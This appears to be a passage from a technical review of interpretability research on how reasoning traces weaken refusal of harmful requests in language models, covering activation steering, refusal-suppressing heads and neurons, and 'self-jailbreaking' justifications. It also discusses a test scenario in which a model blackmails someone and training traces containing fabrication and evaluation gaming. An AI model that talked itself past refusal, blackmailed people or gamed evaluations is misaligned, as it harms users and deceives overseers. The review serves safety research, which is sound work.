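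They then started the distilled Llama model's trace with different opening sentences taken from its own earlier traces, and sampled 15 continuations for each. Some openings with nearly identical meanings led to opposite outcomes. For one request, the average score ranged from 0.00 to 0.98 depending on the opening. But the first sentence didn't always determine the outcome. Of the 23 openings the researchers list for five requests, ten gave the Llama model an average score between 0.1 and 0.9.

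The same sentences had similar effects in the distilled Qwen model, where the scores for that request ranged from 0.06 to 0.93. This is good evidence for the text route, because the Qwen model computes its own internal states from each sentence and only the words pass between the models. But both models learned from traces written by DeepSeek-R1, and they may have picked up the same associations between certain openings and certain endings. A model with a different teacher might not react the same way. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar transfer for multiple-choice questions, cutting traces at set points and giving the partial text to the same model or a different one.

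Given these results, the drop in the refusal signal at the start of the trace could also affect whether the model refuses by making certain opening sentences more likely. Measurements at one position can't show this effect. It would explain an override only if the drop were larger in runs that begin with those sentences.

### Sentences that the model would not have written

Text inserted into a trace may be unlike what the model would write itself, a weakness similar to that of patching in an unnatural activation. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models or taken from the same model's other traces had effects close to zero on the final decision. The researchers also had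 the model resample its next sentence and kept the candidates with the intended meaning. These changed the decision much more, and some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail entirely.

In the blackmail scenario, 25 to 28 per cent of the foreign sentences had no effect on the text around them, compared with 11 per cent of the resampled ones. Models often ignored the foreign sentences or soon reversed them. Experiments with handwritten traces can therefore underestimate how much the reasoning text influences a model. In the refusal experiment, the opening sentences came from the Llama model itself but were foreign to the Qwen model, which makes their effect on Qwen more striking.

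Removing a sentence is harder than it sounds, because the model may make the same point again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the content stayed out of the trace. They measured a sentence's importance by comparing the outcomes with and without that content:

$$I(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid S\text{ absent throughout})\,\|\,p(A\mid S\text{ present})\big)$$

where $A$ is the model's final action. Sentences about the model's own survival took only about one to four rounds to remove, and their importance was 0.001 to 0.003, which is negligible. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. The survival sentences read like motives for blackmail, but the decision hardly depended on them.

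Likewise, in traces that lead to harmful answers, an excuse such as a suggestion that the user has a legitimate purpose might cause the model to comply, or the model might write it when it is already likely to comply. If removing such excuses and preventing the model from writing them again left the harmful-compliance rate unchanged, a head that attends to them would be unlikely to be the cause.

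Another experiment by the same team shows how a hint's influence can spread through a trace. A distilled 14-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions, each with a hint favouring a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, the researchers chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first $i$ sentences of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations. The hinted answer became more frequent as $i$ grew, usually without a jump at any one sentence. Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint, which suggests it reconsidered less.

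If reasoning overrides refusal like this, a head could contribute by slightly changing many word choices. A search that ranks heads at each position separately could miss such a head, because it would have no large effect at any single position.

### Keeping, removing and rewriting the trace

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how activations and reasoning text separately affect refusal. They took 100 requests that the distilled Llama model had refused and shifted its activations away from refusal. The shift reversed 39 per cent of the refusals when the original reasoning trace was kept, 70 per cent when there was no trace, and 94 per cent when the model wrote a new trace under the shift. When the model was given the new trace without the shift, 48 per cent were reversed.

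Four of these conditions form a two-by-two comparison. The rate with the original trace and no shift is zero by selection, because the model had initially refused every request.

| | Original trace | Rewritten trace |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0% | 48% |
| Shift | 39% | 94% |

Changing the activations adds 39 points with the original trace and 46 with the rewritten one. Changing the trace adds 48 points with the original activations and 55 with the changed ones. The two changes contribute about equally here, and together they add 94 points, slightly more than the 87 obtained by summing their separate effects. If they had acted independently on each request, the expected combined rate would have been $1-0.61\times0.52$, or 68 per cent, well below the actual rate. Perhaps the two changes work on different requests, or each weakens refusal on requests where neither could overturn it alone.

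This comparison is strong evidence that the words in a reasoning trace can carry a change in refusal after the original cause of that change is gone. The unaltered model, with its own activations intact, read a trace that it would not have written and complied with nearly half of the requests. It refused the rest, so it can still refuse after reading a trace that another version of itself wrote before complying.

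The researchers also conclude that the original trace was actively reinforcing refusal, because the shift worked on 70 per cent of requests without the trace and only 39 per cent with it. This is plausible, but the results don't include a control run with neither the trace nor the shift. The distilled model might comply with some of these requests just because its usual reasoning is missing. If it complied with 30 per cent, the shift would add only 40 points, about as much as it added with the original trace. In that case, the trace would still support refusal, but it wouldn't make the model more resistant to the shift.

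The length of the reasoning trace could also matter. A trace puts hundreds of tokens of unaltered text between the request and the answer, and later heads can attend to any of them. Replacing the original trace with neutral text of the same length would show whether the original content preserved the refusal.

Yang, Meier and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one distilled model, which limits how far the result applies. Their rates also varied with the layer at which they shifted the activations, and their refusal classifier was 86 per cent accurate. Classification errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 39 and 94 per cent, but the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by only a few points, which could easily be noise.

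More importantly, the model had refused every request in the sample after reasoning, so the sample contains no overrides. Because these traces had led to refusal, they probably tend to support it, whereas the trace in an override presumably favours compliance. The experiment shows that a trace can determine the outcome, and the same design could test overrides if it started from harmful answers and shifted activations towards refusal.

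### Decisions that start before the trace

Similar experiments on another decision suggest why a new trace makes such a difference. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between calling an external tool, such as a search function, and answering without one. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a linear probe predicted this choice before the first token of the trace with an AUROC above 0.9. The probe's accuracy dipped about 5 per cent of the way into the trace and was nearly perfect by the end. Ri and colleagues found a similar dip for refusal.

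To test whether the early signal has an effect, the researchers shifted activations along it in Qwen3-4B, with thinking on and off. They used 100 held-out examples for each direction on each of two benchmarks. At the strongest setting, these shares of decisions changed:

| Change in the decision | Benchmark | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a tool call to none | When2Call | 49% | 18% |
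| From a tool call to none | BFCL | 26% | 20% |
| From none to a tool call | When2Call | 62% | 29% |
| From none to a tool call | BFCL | 53% | 27% |

A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions at all, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction.

This agrees with the refusal results, since in both experiments the shift had the most effect when the model wrote its reasoning while its activations were shifted. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B wrote a new trace under the shift, so the matching refusal condition is the rewritten trace, which also reversed more refusals than no trace. The shift reversed fewer refusals with the original trace than with no trace, but the model had not written that trace under the shift. The new traces were usually longer and often justified the changed decision. In one example, a model that had correctly noted that it had no way to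 play a song produced reasoning that led it to call the volume control.

The model's state before the trace may predict the final decision because it predicts the trace's content, and the trace may still be necessary for that decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the activation shift throughout the run, so their results don't show whether it changed the decision directly or by changing the trace. Giving the new traces to the unaltered model would separate these two effects.

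### A signal that weighs the trace against the request

The unaltered Llama model followed some of the rewritten traces and refused after others. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) proposes a mechanism for what determines whether a model follows a trace, based on GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of GPT-OSS-20B. It identifies three separate directions in the residual stream. The first reflects how harmful the request seems before any reasoning, and the second is a refusal direction like the one in chat models. The third, which the researchers call the mismatch vector, reflects how well the trace fits the request. In their account, the mismatch vector controls whether explicit reasoning overrides the model's initial judgement of harm.

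The experiments shifted activations along each direction and replaced the text of the reasoning trace. Shifting activations along the mismatch direction changed how much the model relied on its own reasoning. At one extreme it acted on the trace almost immediately, and at the other its output expressed self-doubt and looped. Changing both this signal and the trace affected some requests that neither change affected alone. The refusal direction best separated the two kinds of outcome, but shifting activations along it had erratic effects and often produced endless deliberation.

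The proposal could explain why models sometimes recognise harm, argue for answering and still refuse. But evidence from replaced traces could be misleading. A trace that the model didn't write may fit the request badly, and the mismatch direction might mainly detect that the text came from elsewhere. Macar and colleagues found that models tend to ignore or correct such text, which would look much like distrust of their own reasoning. In a natural override, the model writes the whole trace itself. The loops may also reflect general disruption. A fairer test would use only the model's own traces that argue for compliance, and compare the mismatch signal between runs that end in refusal and runs that don't.

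If the signal passes that test, researchers would have a new target for head attribution. Heads that attend to the request and the trace and write along the mismatch direction could affect an override without writing along the refusal direction, so existing rankings of refusal heads could miss them.

### What a head experiment has to vary

A researcher needs both experiments that hold the reasoning text fixed and experiments that change it to attribute an override to a head. The first kind keeps the exact reasoning trace from a run where the model complied, changes the head's output from the end-of-thinking tokens onwards, and samples new answers. If refusals return, the head affects the answer without changing the reasoning text. Changing the head's output along the trace as well, while forcing the same words, would also include its effect through the internal states at those positions.

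The second experiment measures the head's effect through the reasoning text. The researcher changes the head only while the model writes a new trace, then gives that trace to the unaltered model. Running both experiments on the Refusal Suppression Heads would show whether they suppress refusal at the end of the trace or change the reasoning that comes before it.

New traces from the altered model should be compared with new traces from the unaltered model. Suppose a model complies after 60 per cent of its traces for a request, and the researcher has picked a trace that ended in compliance. Even if the head has no effect, only 60 per cent of the new traces will lead to harmful answers, which can look like a fall of 40 points. This problem doesn't arise if the model always selects the most probable token, because the unaltered model would then write the same trace again. But such a test covers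 only one of the many traces the model could write.

How a researcher spends the sampling budget matters too. With $n$ traces and $m$ answers for each, the number of effectively independent answers is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between answers that share a trace. In the six requests with varying outcomes, $\rho$ was close to 1. With $\rho=0.9$, 20 answers for each of five traces are worth only about 5.5 independent answers, and a measured compliance rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 21 points. One answer for each of 100 traces reduces the error to 5 points. This costs far more computation, because the traces are the long part, but a head with a modest effect through the text would otherwise disappear in the noise.

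## What reasoning training changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for the cause of an override by comparing a model before and after it learns to reason. Both versions have the same components, and researchers can give them the same text so that every position matches. But a rise in harmful compliance after training isn't necessarily an override, because the retrained model might comply even without a reasoning trace. Yong and Bach cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues that reasoning models become substantially safer when researchers stop them from thinking, so the trace seems to contribute to harmful compliance in some models.

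### Harmful compliance after mathematics training

Yan and colleagues compared Qwen3 with thinking on and off. They also fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics and then tested them on HEx-PHI. Four of the eight were dense models, and the other four were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP parameters.

Yan and colleagues used three training sets: MATH401, which contains bare arithmetic; MATH500, which covers many areas of mathematics; and GSM8k, which contains school word problems with solutions in several steps. The harmful-compliance rate rose by an average of 0.94 percentage points after training on MATH401, 0.96 after MATH500 and 4.96 after GSM8k. The researchers conclude that harder problems increase harmful compliance more, perhaps because such problems require more varied reasoning.

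These averages only weakly support that conclusion. Without Qwen3-4B, the averages for MATH401 and MATH500 would be slightly negative. GSM8k also has more than 7,400 problems, while the other two sets have about 400 and 500. Even with fewer passes through the data, the models processed six to eight times as many examples from GSM8k, so the amount of training could explain the larger effect.

A copying control gives better evidence. The researchers kept the stories from the GSM8k problems but replaced each math question with one whose answer the model could copy from the story. The table shows the change in harmful compliance in percentage points.

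| Model | GSM8k | Copying control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | +0.29 | −4.77 | 5.06 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.42 | −4.39 | 3.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | −2.18 | 10.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 | −3.66 | 3.61 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +5.75 | −0.55 | 6.30 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | 0.00 | −5.32 | 5.32 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.28 | +7.16 | 4.12 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +16.64 | +13.31 | 3.33 |
| Average | +5.27 | −0.05 | 5.32 |

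The models varied widely around the average of −0.05. Six complied less often after learning to copy, while Mistral-7B and Mixtral complied much more often. In those two, most of the rise after GSM8k would probably have happened with any fine-tuning of this kind. But training on mathematics had a worse effect than copying in all eight models, which is fairly strong evidence that the worked solutions matter. The copied answers were much shorter, however, so part of the difference may come from training on longer answers.

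### The effect of low-effort reasoning

Another experiment kept the length of the reasoning about the same. Yan and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini to find recurring habits in Qwen3-4B's reasoning, which they grouped into three types: confirming an initial answer without checking it, relying on familiar shortcuts, and following instructions only in part. They then had GPT-4o-mini edit two copies of a version of GSM8k with long reasoning traces, adding these habits to one and removing them from the other. The final answers stayed correct.

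Training on the low-effort traces raised harmful compliance in all eight models, by an average of about 15 points. The cleaned traces raised it by only about 2 points on average, and five models became safer. Long reasoning in the training data therefore doesn't have to weaken refusal. But the two versions had nearly the same effect on OLMo2-1B, and Mixtral's harmful compliance rose by 29 points even after training on the cleaned traces.

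The low-effort traces may have taught the model dishonesty as well as laziness, because the category of partly followed instructions includes fabrication and attempts to game an evaluation. If the edited traces contain much of either, the result would be closer to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly elsewhere. Training on careless but honest traces would help separate the two explanations.

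### Neurons that affect both safety and mathematics

Yan and colleagues propose that reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons. They looked for these neurons in the MLP blocks, where they expected fine-tuning to change what a model has learned. Their search had four steps:

1. They added an explicit malicious purpose to each HEx-PHI request, which made refusal much more likely. Qwen3-4B's harmful-compliance rate fell from 22.94 to 5 per cent.
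2. They ran the model on both versions of each request, together with its replies, and recorded each neuron's highest activation over all the tokens.
3. For each pair, they selected the neurons whose activation rose most in the version with the stated purpose.
4. They kept only the neurons that were selected for every pair, and called them safety-critical.

Setting these neurons to zero raised harmful compliance by an average of 13.26 points, while doing the same to random neurons lowered it by 2.19. Mathematics accuracy fell by 18.19 points, compared with 7.32 for random neurons. The researchers conclude that mathematical reasoning is entangled with safety.

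But neurons that pass this test on every pair are likely to be unusually active, and silencing very active neurons may damage almost any ability. A fairer control would silence random neurons with similar activity and also test an unrelated skill, such as translation. Because the recordings included the model's replies, some of the selected neurons may respond only to the wording of a refusal.

To measure entanglement during training, the researchers compared each neuron's activation before fine-tuning, $a_0$, with its activation afterwards, $a_\tau$. They measured how much activations shrank on harmful requests and how much they grew on mathematics problems:

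$$\delta_{\text{safe}}=\frac1n\sum_{a_0>a_\tau}\left|\frac{a_0-a_\tau}{a_\tau}\,a_0\right|,\qquad
\delta_{\text{math}}=\frac1n\sum_{a_\tau>a_0}\left|\frac{a_\tau-a_0}{a_0}\,a_\tau\right|$$

They combined the two in a harmonic mean, the Reciprocal Activation Shift:

$$\text{RAS}=\frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}}+\delta_{\text{math}}}$$

The score is high only if both shifts are large. Shifts of 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.16, while two shifts of 0.25 give 0.25.

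The formula has two weaknesses. Because it divides by an activation, a few neurons can dominate the result. A neuron that falls from 1 to 0.5 on harmful requests adds 1 to the sum, but one that falls from 1 to 0.01 adds 99. The formula also averages the two shifts separately. If one neuron weakens on harmful requests and a different neuron strengthens on mathematics, the score is the same as if a single neuron had done both, so a high score doesn't show that both changes happened in any individual neuron.

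Yan and colleagues then tested whether the score tracks forgetting, meaning the rise in harmful compliance. Over eight checkpoints saved while Qwen3-4B trained on GSM8k, the correlation was 0.89. It was 0.71 in both OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B, and 0.30 in Phi3.5-Mini. The average over the four models was 0.65, compared with 0.06 for random neurons and 0.23 for a measure of how much the model's output probabilities had changed.

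With eight points, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Only Qwen3-4B clearly exceeds that threshold. In OLMo2-1B, the correlation for random neurons was almost as high, at 0.68. The checkpoints also come from a single training run, and any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate. The score may be a useful warning sign in some models, but the correlation can't show that changes in these neurons cause the loss of refusal. To test that, researchers could hold the neurons' behaviour fixed during training and see whether refusal persists and the gains in mathematics disappear.

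### Where the effect appears again

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, tried to reproduce the effect by training models on 10,000 examples of reasoning on mathematics, code and general problems. On HEx-PHI, the rate of harmful answers rose from 10.0 to 20.3 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent in the 7-billion version. The results did not meet their criterion for the effect in the 14-billion version, in small Gemma and Ministral models, or in the 3-billion model after training on a different mathematics dataset. The criterion also requires reasoning scores to hold up, so a model that gave more harmful answers could still fail it by getting worse at reasoning. Ministral got much worse at reasoning but didn't give more harmful answers.

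In the two models that showed the effect, a probe could still separate harmful from harmless requests with about 98 per cent accuracy. A second probe, for predicting whether the model would refuse, became no better than always guessing the more common outcome. About three quarters or more of the models' answers on HEx-PHI were still not harmful, so Zhu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the models recognise harm but no longer act on it. The second probe's failure shows only that the internal states it used no longer predicted which requests the model would refuse. Refusal may instead depend on what the model writes in its trace.

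The researchers also computed a direction for correct reasoning and one for refusal. The two pointed slightly away from each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.13 in the middle and deep layers. Training moved the 7-billion-parameter model's states away from the refusal direction in the layers where safety-related changes were concentrated. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the shifts went both ways and almost cancelled out, even though its rate of harmful answers doubled. Penalizing movement along the refusal direction during training restored safety in both models, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation. When the penalty covered too few layers, the movement could reappear in others, so the researchers had to extend the penalty to more layers.

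### Self-jailbreaking

*Self-Jailbreaking* tries to connect this change in training to what happens during a single reasoning trace. Yong and Bach claim that training on harmless reasoning makes a model more compliant, and that sentences in the model's own trace then lower its perception of harm.

The researchers tested this mainly on s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle examples. They found a compliance direction with system prompts that told the original Qwen model either to help or to refuse. They found a perceived-harmfulness direction with prompts that led the same model to label requests as safe or unsafe. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

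At the last token of a harmful prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B scored strongly positive on the compliance direction and the original model strongly negative. The gap opened in the later layers. As with onset refusal collapse, some of the gap may arise only because the original model is about to reply while s1.1-7B is about to start a reasoning trace.

A retrained version of s1.1-7B is a fairer comparison because it also writes a trace. After Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data, harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2 to 4.9 per cent, and the compliance score also fell. In about 37 per cent of the safe runs, the model still wrote justifications for complying, so such justifications aren't enough on their own to override refusal.

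The researchers tested the effect of these sentences using 102 hand-checked cases. They measured both scores before and after a sentence that justified complying. They then had the model rewrite that sentence until GPT-5 no longer classified it as a justification, leaving all the earlier text unchanged.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original justification | +3.1 | −2.9 |
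| Rewritten sentence | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Because the preceding text was the same, the change in scores must come from the sentence. But a sentence that describes a request as innocent could lower a harmfulness score through its wording alone, without changing the final answer. When the researchers steered activations towards perceived harmfulness right after such a sentence, the model refused more often, and stronger steering had a larger effect. This shows that raising the harm signal can restore refusal, though it doesn't prove that the original fall in the signal caused the model to comply.

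### Does the harm signal last until the answer?

A fall in perceived harmfulness seems to conflict with the plateau that Yin and colleagues found, if that plateau largely reflects recognition of harm. When Yong and Bach asked their reasoning models directly whether the StrongREJECT prompts were safe, the models correctly classified 95 to 99 per cent of them as unsafe. But the question came right after the request, with no trace full of excuses in between, so the result shows that the models can recognise harmful requests, but not whether that recognition persists to the end of a trace.

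In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) took measurements along the reasoning trace in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Probes could identify harmful requests at every sampled position, although their accuracy fell during the reasoning and recovered just before the answer.

The researchers also measured how much each part of the model pushes towards refusal. They converted the internal state $h$ into word scores $z$ and compared a set of refusal words, $\mathcal R$, with a set of compliance words, $\mathcal C$:

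$$\text{RES}(h)=\log\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}e^{z_r(h)}-\log\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}e^{z_c(h)}$$

The refusal writing of an attention layer or MLP block is the change in this score when it adds its output. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average refusal writing for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, then summed the differences over all layers. The MLP total stayed low at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the trace, then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the answer. With thinking off, it was 13.94 at the same point.

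The models thus appear to track harm while they reason but turn it into refusal only when they answer. However, the late jump comes partly from how refusal is measured, because "Sorry" is unlikely to be the next word in the middle of a trace. The results are also averages over harmful requests, so they don't show what happens when a model complies.

The findings may be compatible because a probe's accuracy and a projection measure different things. Suppose harmful requests start with a harm score of 10 and harmless ones with 2. If reasoning lowers the harmful requests' score to 6, a probe can still separate the two groups perfectly, even though the gap between them has halved. The model may still have enough information to recognise harm but too weak a signal to trigger refusal.

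To tell whether a model complies because its harm signal has weakened or because it fails to act on an intact one, researchers would need several reasoning traces for the same request, some ending in refusal and others in compliance. They could measure the harm signal at the end-of-thinking tokens in both groups, using a direction that doesn't also reflect refusal, such as the one Zhao and colleagues computed. A lower signal in the complying runs would support Yong and Bach's account. Equal signals would suggest that later components fail to turn recognised harm into refusal. They would then need to restore the signal to its original size at those tokens while leaving the trace unchanged. If refusals returned, and an equally large change in a random direction had no such effect, the loss of the harm signal would be a likely cause of the compliance.

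### Three ways to train the same base models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied a different kind of reasoning training, teaching models to explain why a request is safe or harmful before answering it. Their results therefore concern how reasoning can support refusal, and are only indirectly relevant to how it overrides refusal.

The researchers trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods. Plain fine-tuning used ordinary answers and refusals, and reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added GPT-4o's explanations to the same data. The third method, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Because ORPO needed a somewhat different set of prompts, the comparison between plain and reasoning-augmented fine-tuning is the best controlled.

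Adding reasoning lowered harmful compliance on StrongREJECT from 34.3 to 6.7 per cent in Llama, from 31.0 to 7.9 per cent in Gemma and from 7.4 to 4.3 per cent in Qwen. It helped less on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, where Llama's rate fell only from 47.8 to 45.3 per cent and Qwen's rose slightly. In one example, Llama's reasoning trace wrongly classified a disguised request as safe, which wouldn't count as an override because the model failed to recognise the harm.

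To find the components involved, the researchers used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and narrowed the search in stages:

1. They patched the residual stream at each layer and kept the five layers with the largest effects.
2. They used attribution patching to estimate the effects of the heads and MLP blocks in those layers.
3. They patched the MLP blocks and the five highest-ranked heads exactly.

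Each patch replaced an activation in a run on a harmful prompt with one from a run on a harmless prompt. A positive effect therefore means the original component supported refusal, and a negative effect means it worked against refusal. An effect of +1 means the patch closed the whole gap between the two runs.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Reasoning-augmented | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 in layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | MLP block in layer 31 dominates (+0.90); head 25 has −0.20 | Effects spread over MLP blocks; head 25 has −0.15 |
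| Gemma-2-9B | All components tested have similar positive effects | MLP blocks in layer 39 (−0.44) and layer 37 (+0.25) stand out; heads have −0.09 to +0.08 | All components tested have similar positive effects |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLP blocks support refusal | MLP block in layer 31 suppresses refusal (−0.36) | MLP block in layer 32 has +0.48; the strongest head has +0.19 |

After reasoning-augmented training, MLP blocks had the largest effects in all three models. Llama's main block supported refusal, while the strongest blocks in Gemma and Qwen worked against it. The shift towards MLP blocks isn't specific to reasoning, since Llama also moved from attention heads towards them under ORPO, which involved no reasoning, and Qwen relied on them after all three kinds of training.

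The leading components in Llama are unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts. When the researchers resampled the prompts 1,000 times, head 25 stayed in the top five in 98.2 per cent of samples after plain fine-tuning, and the layer-31 MLP block stayed there in 99.8 per cent after reasoning-augmented training. Gemma's rankings after plain fine-tuning and ORPO were much less stable, as expected when many components have similar effects.

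The role of these components is less clear. Llama often refused direct harmful requests without writing a reasoning trace, even after it had learned to reason about safety, so the +0.90 may reflect an immediate refusal. Layer 31 is also Llama's last layer if the count starts at 0, so its MLP block receives the output of all earlier components and may mainly turn a decision to refuse into words. Steering head 25 to change Llama's behaviour disrupted its text too much for the researchers to measure refusal reliably.

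Comparing one MLP block with one head is also lopsided, because a block in Llama-3.1-8B has more than 100 times as many parameters as a head. Patching all 32 heads in a layer together would better show whether attention or the MLP block contributes more.

### What a search limited to heads can miss

Other comparisons of trained models also point to MLP blocks. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Harm was already detectable inside the base models, and training didn't consistently make it easier to detect. But the MLP blocks' contribution to refusal increased in all 18 pairs, while attention's increased in only 12. After training, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 63.86 per cent of the positive MLP contribution, up from 23.01 per cent.

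*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) swapped attention and MLP weights between base and aligned models and also located refusal mainly in MLP layers. This fits Zhou and colleagues' earlier result that a chat model stayed nearly as safe when given its base model's attention parameters. Attention heads still matter because they bring information about harm to the position where the model answers. Weng and colleagues found that changing earlier attention outputs altered the refusal signal, and that resetting later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that effect.

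Studying only attention heads can also miss a connection between reasoning and safety. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) switched off the early-layer heads that best predicted correct reasoning. Reasoning got much worse, but safety stayed about the same. When Yan and colleagues silenced MLP neurons, however, both safety and mathematics suffered. Reasoning and safety could use separate heads but share neurons, although the studies also differ in their models and selection methods.

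The search for Refusal Suppression Heads has this gap because Yin and colleagues scored heads and largely left out MLP blocks. Researchers could include the MLP blocks with little extra work by dividing the difference in refusal score between two runs among all the components. For example, the score might be 8 points lower in the complying run, with the heads accounting for 3 of those points and the MLP blocks for 5. A list of suppressing heads would then explain less than half of the direct change. The heads might still have caused some of the other 5 points by changing the MLP blocks' inputs, which path patching could test.

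A head found in one model may not matter as much in another, even when both come from the same base. Head 25's effect on refusal was more than twice as large after plain fine-tuning as after ORPO, and reasoning-augmented training made an MLP block more important. Heads found in a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model therefore need to be retested in Qwen3, or even in the same model after further training.

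Restoring some of a model's original weights after reasoning training could show which parts hold the change. A researcher could take a model that complies with harmful requests more often after the training and restore only its old MLP weights, then, in a separate test, only its old attention weights. If the old MLP weights brought refusal back and the old attention weights didn't, a search among heads would probably miss the main change. The old and new weights may not work well together, so the researcher would also need to check that the model could still reason and answer harmless requests.
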